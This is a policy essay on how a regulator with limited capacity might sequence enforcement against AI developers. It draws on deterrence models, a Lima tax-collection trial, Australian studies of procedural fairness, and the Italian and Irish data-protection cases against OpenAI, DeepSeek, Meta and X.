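In Kleiman's example, two people face a rule that costs each of them $10 to obey, and the authority can impose a $15 penalty only once. Both break the rule, because an even chance of losing $15 is an expected loss of only $7.50. If the authority announces which of them it would punish first, that person obeys to avoid a certain $15 loss. The other would then face the same certain loss, so both obey. *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) develops this idea into a strategy that Kleiman calls "dynamic concentration", in which the authority concentrates on a few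 offenders until they behave, then uses the freed capacity to take on more.

The regulator could also use this strategy to cover more than five developers. If the safeguard is expensive to build but cheap to run, the first five will keep it when the regulator turns to the other five, but they may remove it if it is expensive to run every day.

A regulator can choose which firm to pursue first by conduct rather than by name. For example, it might test every chatbot each quarter and promise to pursue the developer whose chatbot produces the largest share of illegal images. Each developer then has a reason to do slightly better than the next worst, which in turn has a reason to improve. Lemos and Stein (2010) call this kind of process a "cascaded retreat", using the example of drivers who slow down because they cannot rely on others to drive faster. The process would stall if one developer were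 so far behind that the others felt safe.

### A trial in Lima

In 2021 a district of Lima tested a ranked list on 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang designed the trial and describe it in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (2024). The district knew who had not paid, but it could seize money from only about 400 bank accounts a month.

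The researchers randomly divided the taxpayers into two groups. In one, the district followed its usual practice of sending notices to everyone, sending legal warnings to most, waiting about three months and then seizing money mainly from the people who owed the most. In the other, it ranked the taxpayers. It gave the top 400 a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would seize the money. It told the next 400 that this would happen within twelve weeks. It told everyone else only what they owed and that they could move up the list. The district updated the ranking each week, so people moved up as those above them paid.

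Over five months, the district collected 9.2 per cent more tax from the ranked group, or 7.5 per cent more after the researchers adjusted for a few very large payments. It seized almost the same number of accounts in each group (533 and 531) and sent the ranked group far fewer notices and warnings. The district later adopted a simpler version with two rounds of threats.

In Lima, a place at the top of the list greatly increased the chance that someone paid, a place in the second group increased it slightly, and a place in the third group slightly reduced it. In theory, people far down the list should also pay at once, because they foresee that everyone above them will. Most people seem to have responded to their own deadline instead of predicting what their neighbours would do. AI developers have lawyers and watch one another closely, so they might reason further ahead, but a regulator should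 expect a list to affect mainly the developers near the top.

Compliance also takes time, which can justify threatening more firms than the regulator could pursue. Kapon and colleagues give the example of a city that can act against 20 people every ten days. If it threatens 20 at a time and all of them pay, 100 will have paid after fifty days. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60 per cent believe the threat and pay, 150 will have paid. In the trial, the district issued about twice as many direct threats as it had the capacity to carry out, but it needed only about half that capacity. An AI regulator with the staff for one case might give two or three developers a deadline at once, although it would look weak if they all refused.

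### When the list fails

The chain of reasoning fails if the regulator cannot see who is violating. It then has to examine Developer 1 to find out, which takes up all its capacity, so Developer 2 can safely violate. If the regulator instead pools the two developers and examines one at random, each faces a 50 per cent chance of the penalty for violating, and both comply.

A related difficulty arises when regulators can see a violation but can't trace it to a developer, such as an illegal image that any of several models could have produced. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2018) studies this problem in cyberattacks. In its model, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too, probably because suspicion falls on the aggressive one and the others are less likely to be blamed.

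Doubt about the law weakens the threat at the top of the list. If Developer 1 thinks the regulator has only a 30 per cent chance of winning in court, its expected penalty is €30 million, so it violates. The others would probably rely on the same legal argument, so the doubt protects all ten. A regulator in this position may have to win a case before a list can deter violations.

Even when the law is clear, developers may not believe the regulator's promise. If Developer 1 violates and turns out to be hard to fight, the regulator will be tempted to skip it and pursue someone easier, and a developer's place on the list would then be a poor guide to whether it will be pursued. Developer 8 also has to believe that the seven companies ahead of it take the threat seriously. Kapon and colleagues note that people in laboratory experiments rarely reason more than two or three steps ahead. Their remedy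 is to tell each taxpayer when they are near the top of the list and to set a clear deadline, which also makes it obvious if the authority fails to act. It probably helped in Lima that the district had banned tax amnesties during the previous two years.

#### A firm that will not comply

Suppose Developer 3 earns €150 million a year from the violation, so it will violate even if the penalty is certain. Developers 1 and 2 comply, the regulator uses its one case against Developer 3, and Developers 4 to 10 violate because no case is left for them. If the regulator moves Developer 3 to the bottom of the list, the other nine comply and the regulator can still use its case against Developer 3.

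Kapon and colleagues turn this into a formula. They rank each taxpayer by

(1 − q) × D ÷ (q × λ)

where D is the tax owed, q is the chance that the person cannot or will not pay even under threat, and λ is the enforcement capacity that a case against them would use. The top line is the amount that a threat can be expected to bring in, and the bottom line is the capacity it can be expected to use up. An AI regulator could replace the tax owed with the harm that compliance would prevent. With invented figures for three chatbot companies, the scores might be:

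| Company | Illegal images a month | Chance of defying the threat | Capacity a case would use | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized and cooperative | 5,000 | 5% | 1 | 95,000 |
| Largest | 90,000 | 50% | 2 | 45,000 |
| Ignored two letters | 2,000 | 95% | 1 | about 105 |

The regulator puts the cooperative company first in its enforcement order because it will almost never have to carry out its threat against that company. It puts the company that ignored the letters last, although responsive regulation would move that company up the enforcement pyramid first.

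There are two reasons not to apply this formula mechanically. First, it undervalues a case against a defiant developer, which might end with a court ordering the developer to stop. In Kapon and colleagues' model, a case against someone who cannot pay brings in nothing. Second, the formula rewards stubbornness, since a developer that understood it could move down the list by appearing impossible to persuade. A simpler ranking may be good enough. Kapon and colleagues estimate that ranking people only by what they owed would have raised slightly more money in Lima, but would also have led to more seizures.

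#### Cases that take years

The examples so far assume that a case ends within a year. If it takes three years and the developer keeps the feature throughout, the violation is worth €105 million, more than the penalty, so Developer 1 violates even though it is certain to pay. Its case also occupies the regulator for three years, during which the other nine face no risk of a penalty. Italy's investigation of ChatGPT, one of the first AI cases, took more than a year and a half to produce a fine.

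A penalty that grows with each month of violation, or an interim order to switch the feature off, would restore the threat to Developer 1. The order would do so by ending its gain from the violation early. But neither measure frees the regulator's staff, and if Developer 1 keeps fighting, the developers below it are still safe from enforcement until the case ends.

### Targeting by past record

A regulator can also concentrate on firms it has caught before. Each firm then has a reason to comply, whatever it expects its rivals to do, because being caught would bring it closer scrutiny later.

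Winston Harrington published the standard model in 1988 to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules. According to *Regulatory dealing*, this was puzzling because the EPA rarely pursued the violations it found and the expected penalties were small compared with the cost of complying. In the model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups, one with light inspection and one with frequent inspection and higher fines. A firm caught violating in the lightly inspected group moves to the strict one and can return after an inspector finds it complying.

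Suppose complying costs a firm €35 million a year, the largest fine the law allows is €100 million, and the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of inspecting each firm in the strict group. The expected fine is €30 million, so a firm that considered only the current year would violate and save €5 million. But complying also gives the firm a 30 per cent chance of returning to the relaxed group. The firm will comply if that return is worth more than about €17 million, because 30 per cent of €17 million is roughly the €5 million it would save by violating. The return is worth more than that, because even one year in the relaxed group saves the firm €35 million.

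Harrington's scheme saves on enforcement because a firm expects to violate the rules while it is in the relaxed group. The scheme therefore gets firms to comply some of the time, on a budget that would otherwise get no compliance.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result relies heavily on assuming that firms are identical and that the regulator knows what compliance costs them. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, found that volunteers playing the game in a laboratory changed their behaviour less sharply between the two groups than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* offers a different explanation of the puzzle, which is that the EPA tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

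*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence. The EPA labels repeat offenders against its air pollution rules "high priority violators" and exposes them to high fines. The study covers 2007 to 2013 and, according to Figueiredo's summary, 107,705 plants. It models how each plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment, and uses the plants' behaviour to estimate what investment, fines and the label itself cost them. It then simulates an EPA that ignores past violations. When this simulated EPA collected the same amount in fines, pollution damage was 164 per cent higher. To keep the damage the same, it had to raise fines by 519 per cent, to about six times their actual level.

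These large effects come from a simulation, since the EPA never stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. They also depend on a long-running programme in which plants could expect to deal with the same regulator for years. When an AI regulator brings its first case under a new law, no developer has a record of violations under that law. The regulator can start building records cheaply by testing every product, sending dated warnings and testing again. By the time it can afford a case, it will know which developers were warned and did nothing.

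This would put the company that ignored two letters near the front of the queue, while the formula from Lima would put it at the back. The right choice depends on why the company ignored them. If it would defy even a certain penalty, a case against it could occupy the regulator for years while the others do as they like. But ignoring a letter carries no penalty, and plenty of firms that do so might still comply with a deadline backed by a €100 million penalty. The regulator can find out by setting such a deadline, provided it is prepared to bring the case if the company misses it.

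## What happens when enforcement is seen as unfair

In the models that support concentrating enforcement on a few firms, a firm cares only about the penalty it expects. A real firm that is targeted first may also decide that the regulator has treated it unfairly. It may then delay, appeal or campaign when it would otherwise have complied, and its rivals may support it.

In the chatbot example, the first target could make four complaints, which people often merge into one:

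- The other five companies do the same thing.
- The regulator knew about these images for years and did nothing.
- The regulator chose this company for political reasons.
- The regulator gave no reasons and did not listen to the company's reply.

A regulator would have to answer each complaint differently, so it helps to know which of them actually make firms comply less.

### Fair treatment and favourable results

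Procedural fairness is whether those subject to a decision see it as neutral, explained and open to their reply. The psychologist Tom Tyler separates this from whether the decision goes their way. His *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (2023), a research overview, divides procedural fairness into fair decision-making, which includes having a say, and decent personal treatment. According to Murphy's *The role of trust in nurturing compliance* (2004), Tyler argues that people's willingness to accept a decision depends more on how the authority reached it than on whether they won, though he accepts that they are happier when they win. This matters for the first developer a regulator targets, because the regulator can still give it a fair process when the result will be unwelcome.

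According to the political scientist Margaret Levi's theory of contingent consent, as Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) summarise it in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, governments secure compliance by striking a bargain that citizens see as just. The bargain binds everyone, so people comply more readily when they believe the state makes others comply. In a survey of 299 American taxpayers that Murphy cites, those who had less trust in the government and in other citizens admitted to more evasion. On Levi's account, enforcing against one AI company first is less of a danger than never enforcing against the other five.

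### The Australian tax schemes

During the 1990s, tens of thousands of Australians put money into schemes that promoters sold as legal ways to pay less tax. The Senate Economics References Committee's *A recommended resolution and Settlement* (2002) gives the Australian Taxation Office's example of a man who put $10,000 in cash into tea trees and claimed $30,000 in deductions. The other $20,000 was a loan that he had to repay only out of future profits. The deductions saved him $14,610 in tax, so he was $4,610 ahead before the trees had earned anything.

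The tax office began looking into such schemes in 1987 but did not move to recover the money until 1998. It then cancelled deductions going back up to six years and demanded the tax at once, with interest and penalties. About 42,000 investors received these demands, according to Murphy. The office's own figures are higher, with more than 57,000 people already facing action and another 8,000 to come (Parliament of Australia, 2002). More than three years later, over half of the investors still refused to settle.

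For *Procedural justice and tax compliance*, Murphy (2004) interviewed 29 of the investors in and around the gold-mining town of Kalgoorlie in October 2001. All but four said they had checked the scheme with an accountant, solicitor or other adviser before investing. They found the tax office's letters baffling and threatening, and thought the letters branded them as cheats. They also resented how long the office had taken to act. One woman, whose sister had been investing since 1995, had assumed that "by now if it was bad, the government would have stopped it". The delay also increased the bills, because interest ran from the date of the original deduction. Another investor expected to owe about $10,000 and got a bill for $40,000.

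One of Murphy's interviewees had started paying carpenters and plumbers in cash, just to make the tax office lose money. Regulators should fear this response most, because it spreads to rules that were never in dispute. But Murphy found her interviewees by starting with the most vocal investors in town, so we can't tell from the interviews how common it was.

Her postal survey is more representative. She wrote to 6,000 investors, chosen at random from the office's files, and received 2,292 usable replies between January and July 2002. Respondents' average trust in the office was 2.40 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.03 among taxpayers in general, and 89 per cent said the office's action had damaged their trust. Murphy measured resistance by asking whether they agreed with six statements, including that people need to take a stand against the office.

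Investors' views on whether the office's decisions favoured them explained 12 per cent of the variation in resistance, and their trust in the office explained another 23 per cent. Trust was much more closely related to whether they thought the office was fair and neutral than to whether its decisions favoured them. When Murphy used the size of each investor's debt in place of their opinion of the decisions, trust was still the better predictor of resistance.

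This survey, however, measured resistance as an attitude, not as a refusal to pay. Someone who agrees that the office "pushes you around" (resistance) will probably also agree that it takes advantage of the vulnerable (low trust), so part of the link may come from the similarity of the questions. We also don't know how much these investors trusted the office before 1998. Some may have refused to pay first and found reasons to distrust it afterwards. Murphy tested for this statistically and found no sign of it, but she concedes that a survey taken after the dispute began cannot rule it out. Murphy, Bradford and Jackson later used a better design in *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders* (2016), surveying 359 tax offenders three times. The American Judges Association welcomed the results in *Procedural Fairness Works* (2015) as support for its own campaign on fair procedure, but the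 participants were already offenders, so the surveys still could not show how much they had trusted the office beforehand.

The best evidence on what investors actually did comes from the end of the dispute. In February 2002 the office offered to drop penalties and interest for investors who were victims of aggressive marketing and bad advice. It gave them two interest-free years to pay and explained the terms properly, and 87 per cent accepted. Murphy thinks the offer worked because the office had stopped treating them as cheats. That may be right, but an investor who cared only about money would also have had good reason to settle, because the offer was far cheaper than the original demand and the Federal Court ruled for the office in three scheme cases that year.

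### Nursing homes that had a say

Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite had records of both what organisations did and what their managers felt. In 1987 the Australian government took over the inspection of nursing homes and introduced 31 new standards, from health care to residents' privacy. Teams of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, rated it on every standard and then discussed the ratings with its staff. The researchers followed 410 homes, and inspectors returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later.

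Braithwaite and Makkai found in *Trust and Compliance* (1994) that compliance improved after inspections in which nursing home managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. This doesn't prove that trust caused the improvement. Inspectors showed more distrust towards homes at risk of slipping into poor care, and some of those homes might have got worse under any inspector.

In their 1996 study of procedural fairness, Makkai and Braithwaite asked directors whether inspectors were consistent from one home to another, unbiased and respectful of directors' rights, whether mistakes were easy to correct, and whether the director had been able to influence the process. Of these five elements, only influence over the process predicted which homes improved. Directors who felt that inspectors had listened to them and taken notice tended to run homes that met more standards the second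 time. Neither a score combining all five elements nor inspectors' courtesy predicted improvement.

Inspectors' use of praise also predicted improvement. A home whose inspectors used praise one standard deviation more than average went on to meet about one and a half more of the 31 standards. The penalties that directors expected made no measurable difference. This fits an earlier analysis of the same homes, Braithwaite and Makkai's *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991), which found some support for the idea that the chance of detection matters, but none for the idea that the severity of the sanction does.

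However, directors answered the questions about fairness after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors more kindly. Makkai and Braithwaite also consider whether directors with more influence talked inspectors into better ratings, but they think this unlikely because independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed almost perfectly.

### Which complaints lower compliance

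Of the four complaints, not being heard has the strongest evidence as a cause of lower compliance, because it is the only one linked to a change in recorded behaviour. The evidence on giving reasons is weaker. *ATO criticised over tax schemes* (Liondis 2001) reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had asked the tax office to tell investors more about why it allowed or disallowed their claims, and that the office refused. The later offer came with a full explanation and succeeded, but it also included a large discount. Explaining a decision takes a regulator little effort, so it is worth doing even without strong evidence. But a letter explaining why the regulator chose a company does not replace a meeting where the company might change the regulator's mind.

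A company's control over the outcome may matter as much as a hearing. A nursing home inspector in New Jersey told the researchers that homes there rarely appealed a ban on new admissions, because the ban ended as soon as they fixed the problem. An AI regulator could similarly write an order that lets a chatbot company restore its image feature on the day its filter passes a test.

The complaint about past tolerance also has fairly good support, though mainly from what investors said about their own motives. The Senate committee recommended waiving penalties and interest, partly because the tax office had not signalled its view early enough, but it insisted that investors repay the tax itself because letting them keep it would be unfair to everyone else. The nursing homes' new inspection programme broke completely with the past and everyone knew it, yet directors agreed on average with 28.5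 of the 31 ratings they received. Organisations can evidently accept a sudden change of policy, but the investors objected to paying for years in which the office had accepted their returns. An AI regulator that has ignored a violation for some time can avoid much of this resentment by announcing a date and penalising only violations that happen after it.

A first target will probably complain most often that others did the same, and neither Australian case tests this complaint well. The tax office pursued tens of thousands of investors, and nursing home inspections were routine, so few people could say that the authority had singled them out. Nursing home directors who thought inspectors were inconsistent were less satisfied with the programme, but their homes were no less likely to improve. The inspectors were in fact very consistent, so the study cannot show what happens when a regulator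 does treat similar organisations differently.

The closest test is a 1996 experiment by Worsham, which Murphy describes. Participants who learned that someone else had been treated unfairly reported becoming less compliant, but those who experienced inconsistent tax enforcement themselves did not become less compliant. If companies behave the same way, unfairly singling one out would reduce compliance among the others rather than in the company itself. This is only one experiment, however, and its result contrasts with Shimshack and Ward's finding that American paper mills complied more after a regulator fined a neighbouring mill. The mills may have thought those fines were deserved.

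The tax case does involve one kind of selection, because the office billed the investors while 115 promoters and advisers were still under investigation. The Senate committee attributed the difficulty of prosecuting promoters to a shortage of resources, a high standard of proof and poor coordination between agencies. It wanted tough measures against promoters to accompany any concession to investors. An AI regulator would invite the same criticism if it started with small companies that had built apps on someone else's model, rather than with the model's developer, because the small companies were easier to pursue.

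None of these studies measured the effect of a choice that looked political. Murphy's survey comes closest. Investors who thought the tax office was neutral trusted it much more, but neutrality there meant honesty, equal consideration and reliance on facts. The question about bias in the nursing home study covered race, sex, age and nationality, and very few directors had any complaint. *Tax Office Prosecutions*, an analysis of Australian tax enforcement, lists possible enforcement biases among the things that undermine prosecution. Political selection could plausibly reduce compliance, perhaps more than anything else on the list, but the evidence doesn't establish that it would.

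### Companies with lawyers and allies

An investor in Kalgoorlie with a $40,000 bill may refuse to pay out of anger. A large AI developer takes legal advice before it responds, and it may allege unfairness whether or not anyone at the company feels wronged. It can argue unequal treatment in court, lobby the legislature and ask its home government for help. The American government has already accused the European Commission of bias against American technology companies. When a large developer complains, its sincerity matters less than whether judges, politicians and other developers believe the complaint.

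Even some of the Australian investors acted together. Eleven of the 29 whom Murphy interviewed had joined "fighting funds" to contest their debts. The Senate committee condemned promoters for stirring up investors against the tax office to distract from the promoters' own conduct, and for spreading the false claim that subscribers to such funds would have to repay at most five cents in the dollar. A developer that expects to be second or third in line for enforcement has a similar reason to support the first developer's campaign against the regulator.

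There is little research on how larger companies respond to unfairness. Makkai and Braithwaite cite an American study of people acting for companies in civil lawsuits, who had to choose between accepting an arbitrator's award and going to trial. How fair they thought the arbitration had been helped to explain their choice, which is encouraging for a regulator that wants to avoid years of appeals. Murphy cites research in which executives at the subsidiaries of multinational companies complied more with head office's decisions when they trusted its managers. However, unlike a regulator, a head office can promote or dismiss those executives.

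In the most relevant study, *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues (2018) used hypothetical scenarios to examine corporate offending. They found that fairness and legitimacy mattered only when managers dealt directly with the regulator. Managers at the five chatbot companies that are watching may therefore care little about how courteously or openly the regulator treats the sixth. This differs from Worsham's result, but the participants in that experiment were taxpayers. The finding about managers is probably the better guide to AI companies, although it rests on what people said they would do. It also gives a regulator a reason to speak to all six companies before acting against one, because fair treatment can then influence all of them.

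Some resentment never reaches a court. The head of an American nursing home association told Makkai and Braithwaite that homes which thought a fine unfair would take the money out of food or medical supplies and blame the government for what happened to the patients. The remark came from a lobbyist and may have been partly a threat. But a developer could likewise pay a fine from its safety budget, and a regulator that checked only whether the company had paid would not find out.

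## Italy and ChatGPT

For nine hours on 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers. OpenAI, the American company that develops the chatbot, fixed the fault the same day. The fault may have affected 440 people in Italy, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, later fined the company.

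Ten days after the leak, the authority, usually called the Garante, issued an emergency order. It temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI switched ChatGPT off there. Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did nothing to check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. The Garante also objected to ChatGPT's false statements about real people.

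The ban changed the product within weeks. The €15 million fine that followed 19 months later did not survive in court.

### The conditions for return

On 11 April 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. Seven, due by 30 April, required OpenAI to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, let people object to this, let them correct or delete false information about themselves, and ask users their age. The other two gave OpenAI until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance with the Garante, and until the end of May to propose a proper system of age checks.

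OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and the service came back about a month after the ban.

OpenAI had already begun some of these changes. In February it had put up an online form for users who did not want it to train on their conversations. But people who had never used ChatGPT, and whose data OpenAI had collected from the web, had no way to object. OpenAI confirmed at its hearing that it gave them one only after the Garante intervened. Until then, it had also let people sign up without asking their age. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the French cookie figures, because the changes have dates and OpenAI acknowledged the reason for at least one of them.

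A 12-year-old could get past the new age question by typing a false date of birth. OpenAI later hired a firm called Yoti to check ages from a selfie, an identity document or a payment card, but only for users in Italy. False statements about people were harder to fix, and when OpenAI could not correct one, it stopped the chatbot from giving any information about that person.

The ban ended when the company complied, much like the bans on new admissions at New Jersey nursing homes. It is less clear why OpenAI complied so quickly, because Italy was a tiny market for it. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports a company spokesperson's statement that the later fine was nearly 20 times what OpenAI had earned in Italy during the period concerned, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. OpenAI may have worried more about other countries copying the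 ban. Authorities in Spain, France and Germany opened their own investigations that spring, and on 13 April the European Data Protection Board, which includes the national authorities, set up a task force on ChatGPT.

### Why OpenAI?

The Garante opened its investigation after reading press reports about the leak. It did not begin by surveying chatbots and ranking their developers.

The leak did too little harm to be a good reason for choosing a developer. The Garante rated OpenAI's failure to report the leak as a minor violation, which accounted for only €320,000 of the €15 million fine. But ChatGPT was a defensible target because it had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and its training data could have included information about almost anyone in the country who had ever appeared on a public website.

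OpenAI also had no establishment in the EU, so Italy could pursue it alone. Google, Meta and Microsoft have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish authority regulates them for most purposes (PPC Land, 2026).

A regulator that reacts to a public event can easily answer the charge that it chose its target for political reasons. The choice still depends partly on luck, because a rival with the same faults but no leak might have attracted no attention.

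Much of the evidence on whether rivals had the same faults comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in the answer. It told the Garante that age checks went beyond normal market practice, that inaccuracy was a problem for all generative AI, and that a November 2023 study had found its models made things up less often than those of its main competitors.

In February 2023, before it acted against ChatGPT, the Garante issued a similar emergency order against Replika, a companion chatbot made by the American company Luka. When it fined Luka €5 million in 2025, it found that the company had identified no proper legal basis for using people's data, had published an inadequate privacy policy and had not checked users' ages. So at least one other chatbot had much the same faults as ChatGPT at about the same time. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report of July 2026, the Garante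 has since fined the company behind Character.AI, which lets users chat with invented characters, €158,000 for failings that included poor privacy information and weak protection of children.

None of this shows whether OpenAI's largest rivals were any better in March 2023, because the Garante's cases cover only the companies it chose to investigate.

### The fine

The Garante sent OpenAI information requests in April and October 2023, opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024 and decided the case on 2 November 2024. The €15 million fine was about 1.6 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023. It had three parts:

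- €9 million for launching ChatGPT without a documented legal basis for training, adequate privacy information or age checks
- €5.68 million for mishandling the information campaign
- €320,000 for failing to report the leak to the Garante

The second item is surprisingly large: more than a third of the fine was for breaching the conditions for lifting the ban. OpenAI had bought space in two newspapers and arranged for its chief technology officer to give an interview, but it had not agreed the campaign with the Garante, which also thought it too small. Conditions like these can give a regulator a violation that is much easier to prove than the original one. It is easier to establish whether OpenAI had agreed a campaign with the Garante by 15 May than whether it had a legal basis for training on the public web.

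The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and went to court. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), deals with only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that Italy no longer had the right to decide the case. The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

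### The lead-authority rule

The GDPR applies across the EU, but national authorities enforce it. For a company that operates in several countries, the rule for deciding which authority is in charge works like this:

1. Each authority normally enforces the law in its own country.
2. If the company has an establishment in the EU and its processing affects people in more than one member state, the authority in the country of its main or only establishment becomes the lead authority. It runs the case and shows its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object.
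3. If the company has no establishment in the EU, it has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it separately.
4. If that company sets up an establishment while a case is still open, the case moves to the authority in the country it has chosen. Only a final decision fixes competence for good.

The fourth step, which the GDPR does not spell out, comes from the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which the French and Swedish authorities had requested. The Board wanted a cut-off that everyone could easily identify, and it thought the authority in the company's new home would be better placed to enforce a decision. Because it saw that companies might move to find a gentler regulator, it required the new establishment to be real and lasting, and told authorities to check that it was.

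The dates decided OpenAI's case:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI reports the leak to the Irish authority but not to the Garante |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates a subsidiary in Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues the ban |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens formal proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment |
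| 2 November 2024 | The Garante decides on the fine |

Under the rule, Italy could ban ChatGPT in 2023, when OpenAI had no lead authority. The court also accepted that Italy had properly opened proceedings in January 2024. Twenty days later Ireland became the lead authority, and the Garante should have handed it the file.

The Garante knew about the rule and thought it had complied. It divided the alleged violations into those that were still going on in February 2024 and those that had already ended. It sent the complaint about false statements to Ireland because ChatGPT was still making them. It kept the rest, such as the unreported leak, because it believed Italy could still punish violations that had ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment.

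This argument had some basis, since the Board had written that its opinion concerned questions that "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It added that under the Garante's approach, a judge would have to examine each violation in detail just to find out whether the authority had been entitled to rule on it, and several authorities might handle pieces of the same case. It also noted that other national authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

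In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find this unpersuasive. A lead authority gets its competence from the company's establishment, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT before it had one in Ireland. Christakis and Monga doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI was established there. If it can't, the judgment has left no regulator able to punish that conduct. The Board's opinion supports the opposite view, since it says the new lead authority takes over the pending case and can use the evidence already collected. But the opinion is guidance, not legislation, and Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may need to settle the question.

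Under the judgment, other developers could also launch from abroad, wait to see which authorities opened cases, and then set up in the country whose regulator they preferred. The court made no finding that OpenAI had done this, and OpenAI told the Garante that it was already planning the Irish subsidiary before the leak. The requirement of a real establishment makes the tactic harder but may not prevent it. OpenAI went from incorporating the subsidiary to recognition in less than 11 months, while the Garante took 19 months to go from the ban to the fine.

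### What has happened since

The judgment comes from a single judge at first instance. In June 2026, after the court had published its reasons, PPC Land reported that the Garante could still appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases. There appears to be no public report of an appeal.

Ireland has had the complaint about false statements since the Garante's decision of November 2024. But according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written just after the judgment, only the Garante had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. Several other authorities had begun investigations in 2023, and one official had said privately that a decision was ready.

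Even a decision from Ireland might not lead to quick payment. The campaign group noyb calculated in 2025 that Ireland had collected only 0.6 per cent of the fines it had imposed on large companies, with billions of euros still under appeal. Court challenges are common elsewhere too. Alliance Risk figures reported by PPC Land suggest that courts have annulled, or are still considering, nearly 40 per cent by value of the fines announced under the GDPR since 2018.

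Other developers could conclude from the Italian case that a regulator can take a popular chatbot off the market in ten days, and that it can work on a fine for a year and a half and get nothing. However, the regulator's loss is weak evidence about the strength of the law itself. No developer can cite it as proof that training on personal data without a documented legal basis is legal.

The ban may also have worked against the Garante. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the 2023 investigations with helping to push OpenAI and other AI companies to set up in Europe and publish privacy policies for European users. Its claim that none of this would have happened voluntarily goes too far, because OpenAI already had plans for Ireland. But if the pressure did speed up the move, Italy lost the case sooner as a result.

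### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Garante used the same emergency approach against DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company with no establishment in the EU. The ban was still in force in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum says this is because DeepSeek failed to engage with the GDPR's requirements, and regards the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market.

OpenAI was willing to change its product to return to Italy. A developer that doesn't care about the Italian market has no such incentive to change, so a ban may keep its service away from people in Italy without improving it for anyone. A ban can still be worthwhile, especially if the regulator is mainly concerned about harm to its own population, but it is less useful if the regulator hopes to change how the company trains its models.

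About a dozen European authorities were investigating DeepSeek in 2026. Christakis and Monga use the company as an example of what the Rome judgment could lead to. If DeepSeek got an establishment recognized in one EU country a month before the first fine, every open case would have to move to that country.

### Two Irish cases in 2024

In 2024, the Irish authority handled two disputes over training AI on public social media posts. Meta planned to train its language models on Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. X was using its European users' posts to train Grok, a chatbot from its sister company xAI.

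The Irish authority negotiated with Meta, which agreed in June 2024 to pause its plans. During the pause, which lasted nearly a year, the authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training, which the Board adopted in December. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output.

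With X, the authority went to the Irish High Court in August 2024 and asked for an urgent order to stop the training. X agreed to a permanent suspension of the disputed processing, and the case ended in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers in an AI case before. (The investigations of sexualised images made with Grok began later and concern a different problem.)

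The difference in treatment looks reasonable on these facts. Meta had not yet begun the training it proposed, so negotiating with it did Europeans little harm. X was already using the posts, and each week of negotiation would have allowed more training. Treating the two companies differently is also roughly consistent with responsive regulation. But Ireland's reasons may have been different, and two cases are too few to show that either method works better.

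Neither company paid a fine or received a ruling that it had broken the law. This limits what other developers could learn, and they might ignore a rival's settlement much as the American paper mills ignored formal notices without fines. They could still use the Board's opinion from the Meta case, which was the first Europe-wide guidance on training AI models with personal data.

Ireland had a large advantage over Italy because it was already the lead authority for both companies. Neither could move the case by opening an office elsewhere in the EU during the proceedings. A company could in principle relocate its real European headquarters, but that is a much bigger step than creating a first one.

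### Choosing a case the regulator can finish

A regulator choosing its first target should estimate how long the case will take and whether it will still have jurisdiction when the case ends. This matters most when the candidates are otherwise similar. If two chatbot companies cause about the same harm and one could move to another authority's jurisdiction within a year, a regulator whose cases take 18 months should probably start with the other company.

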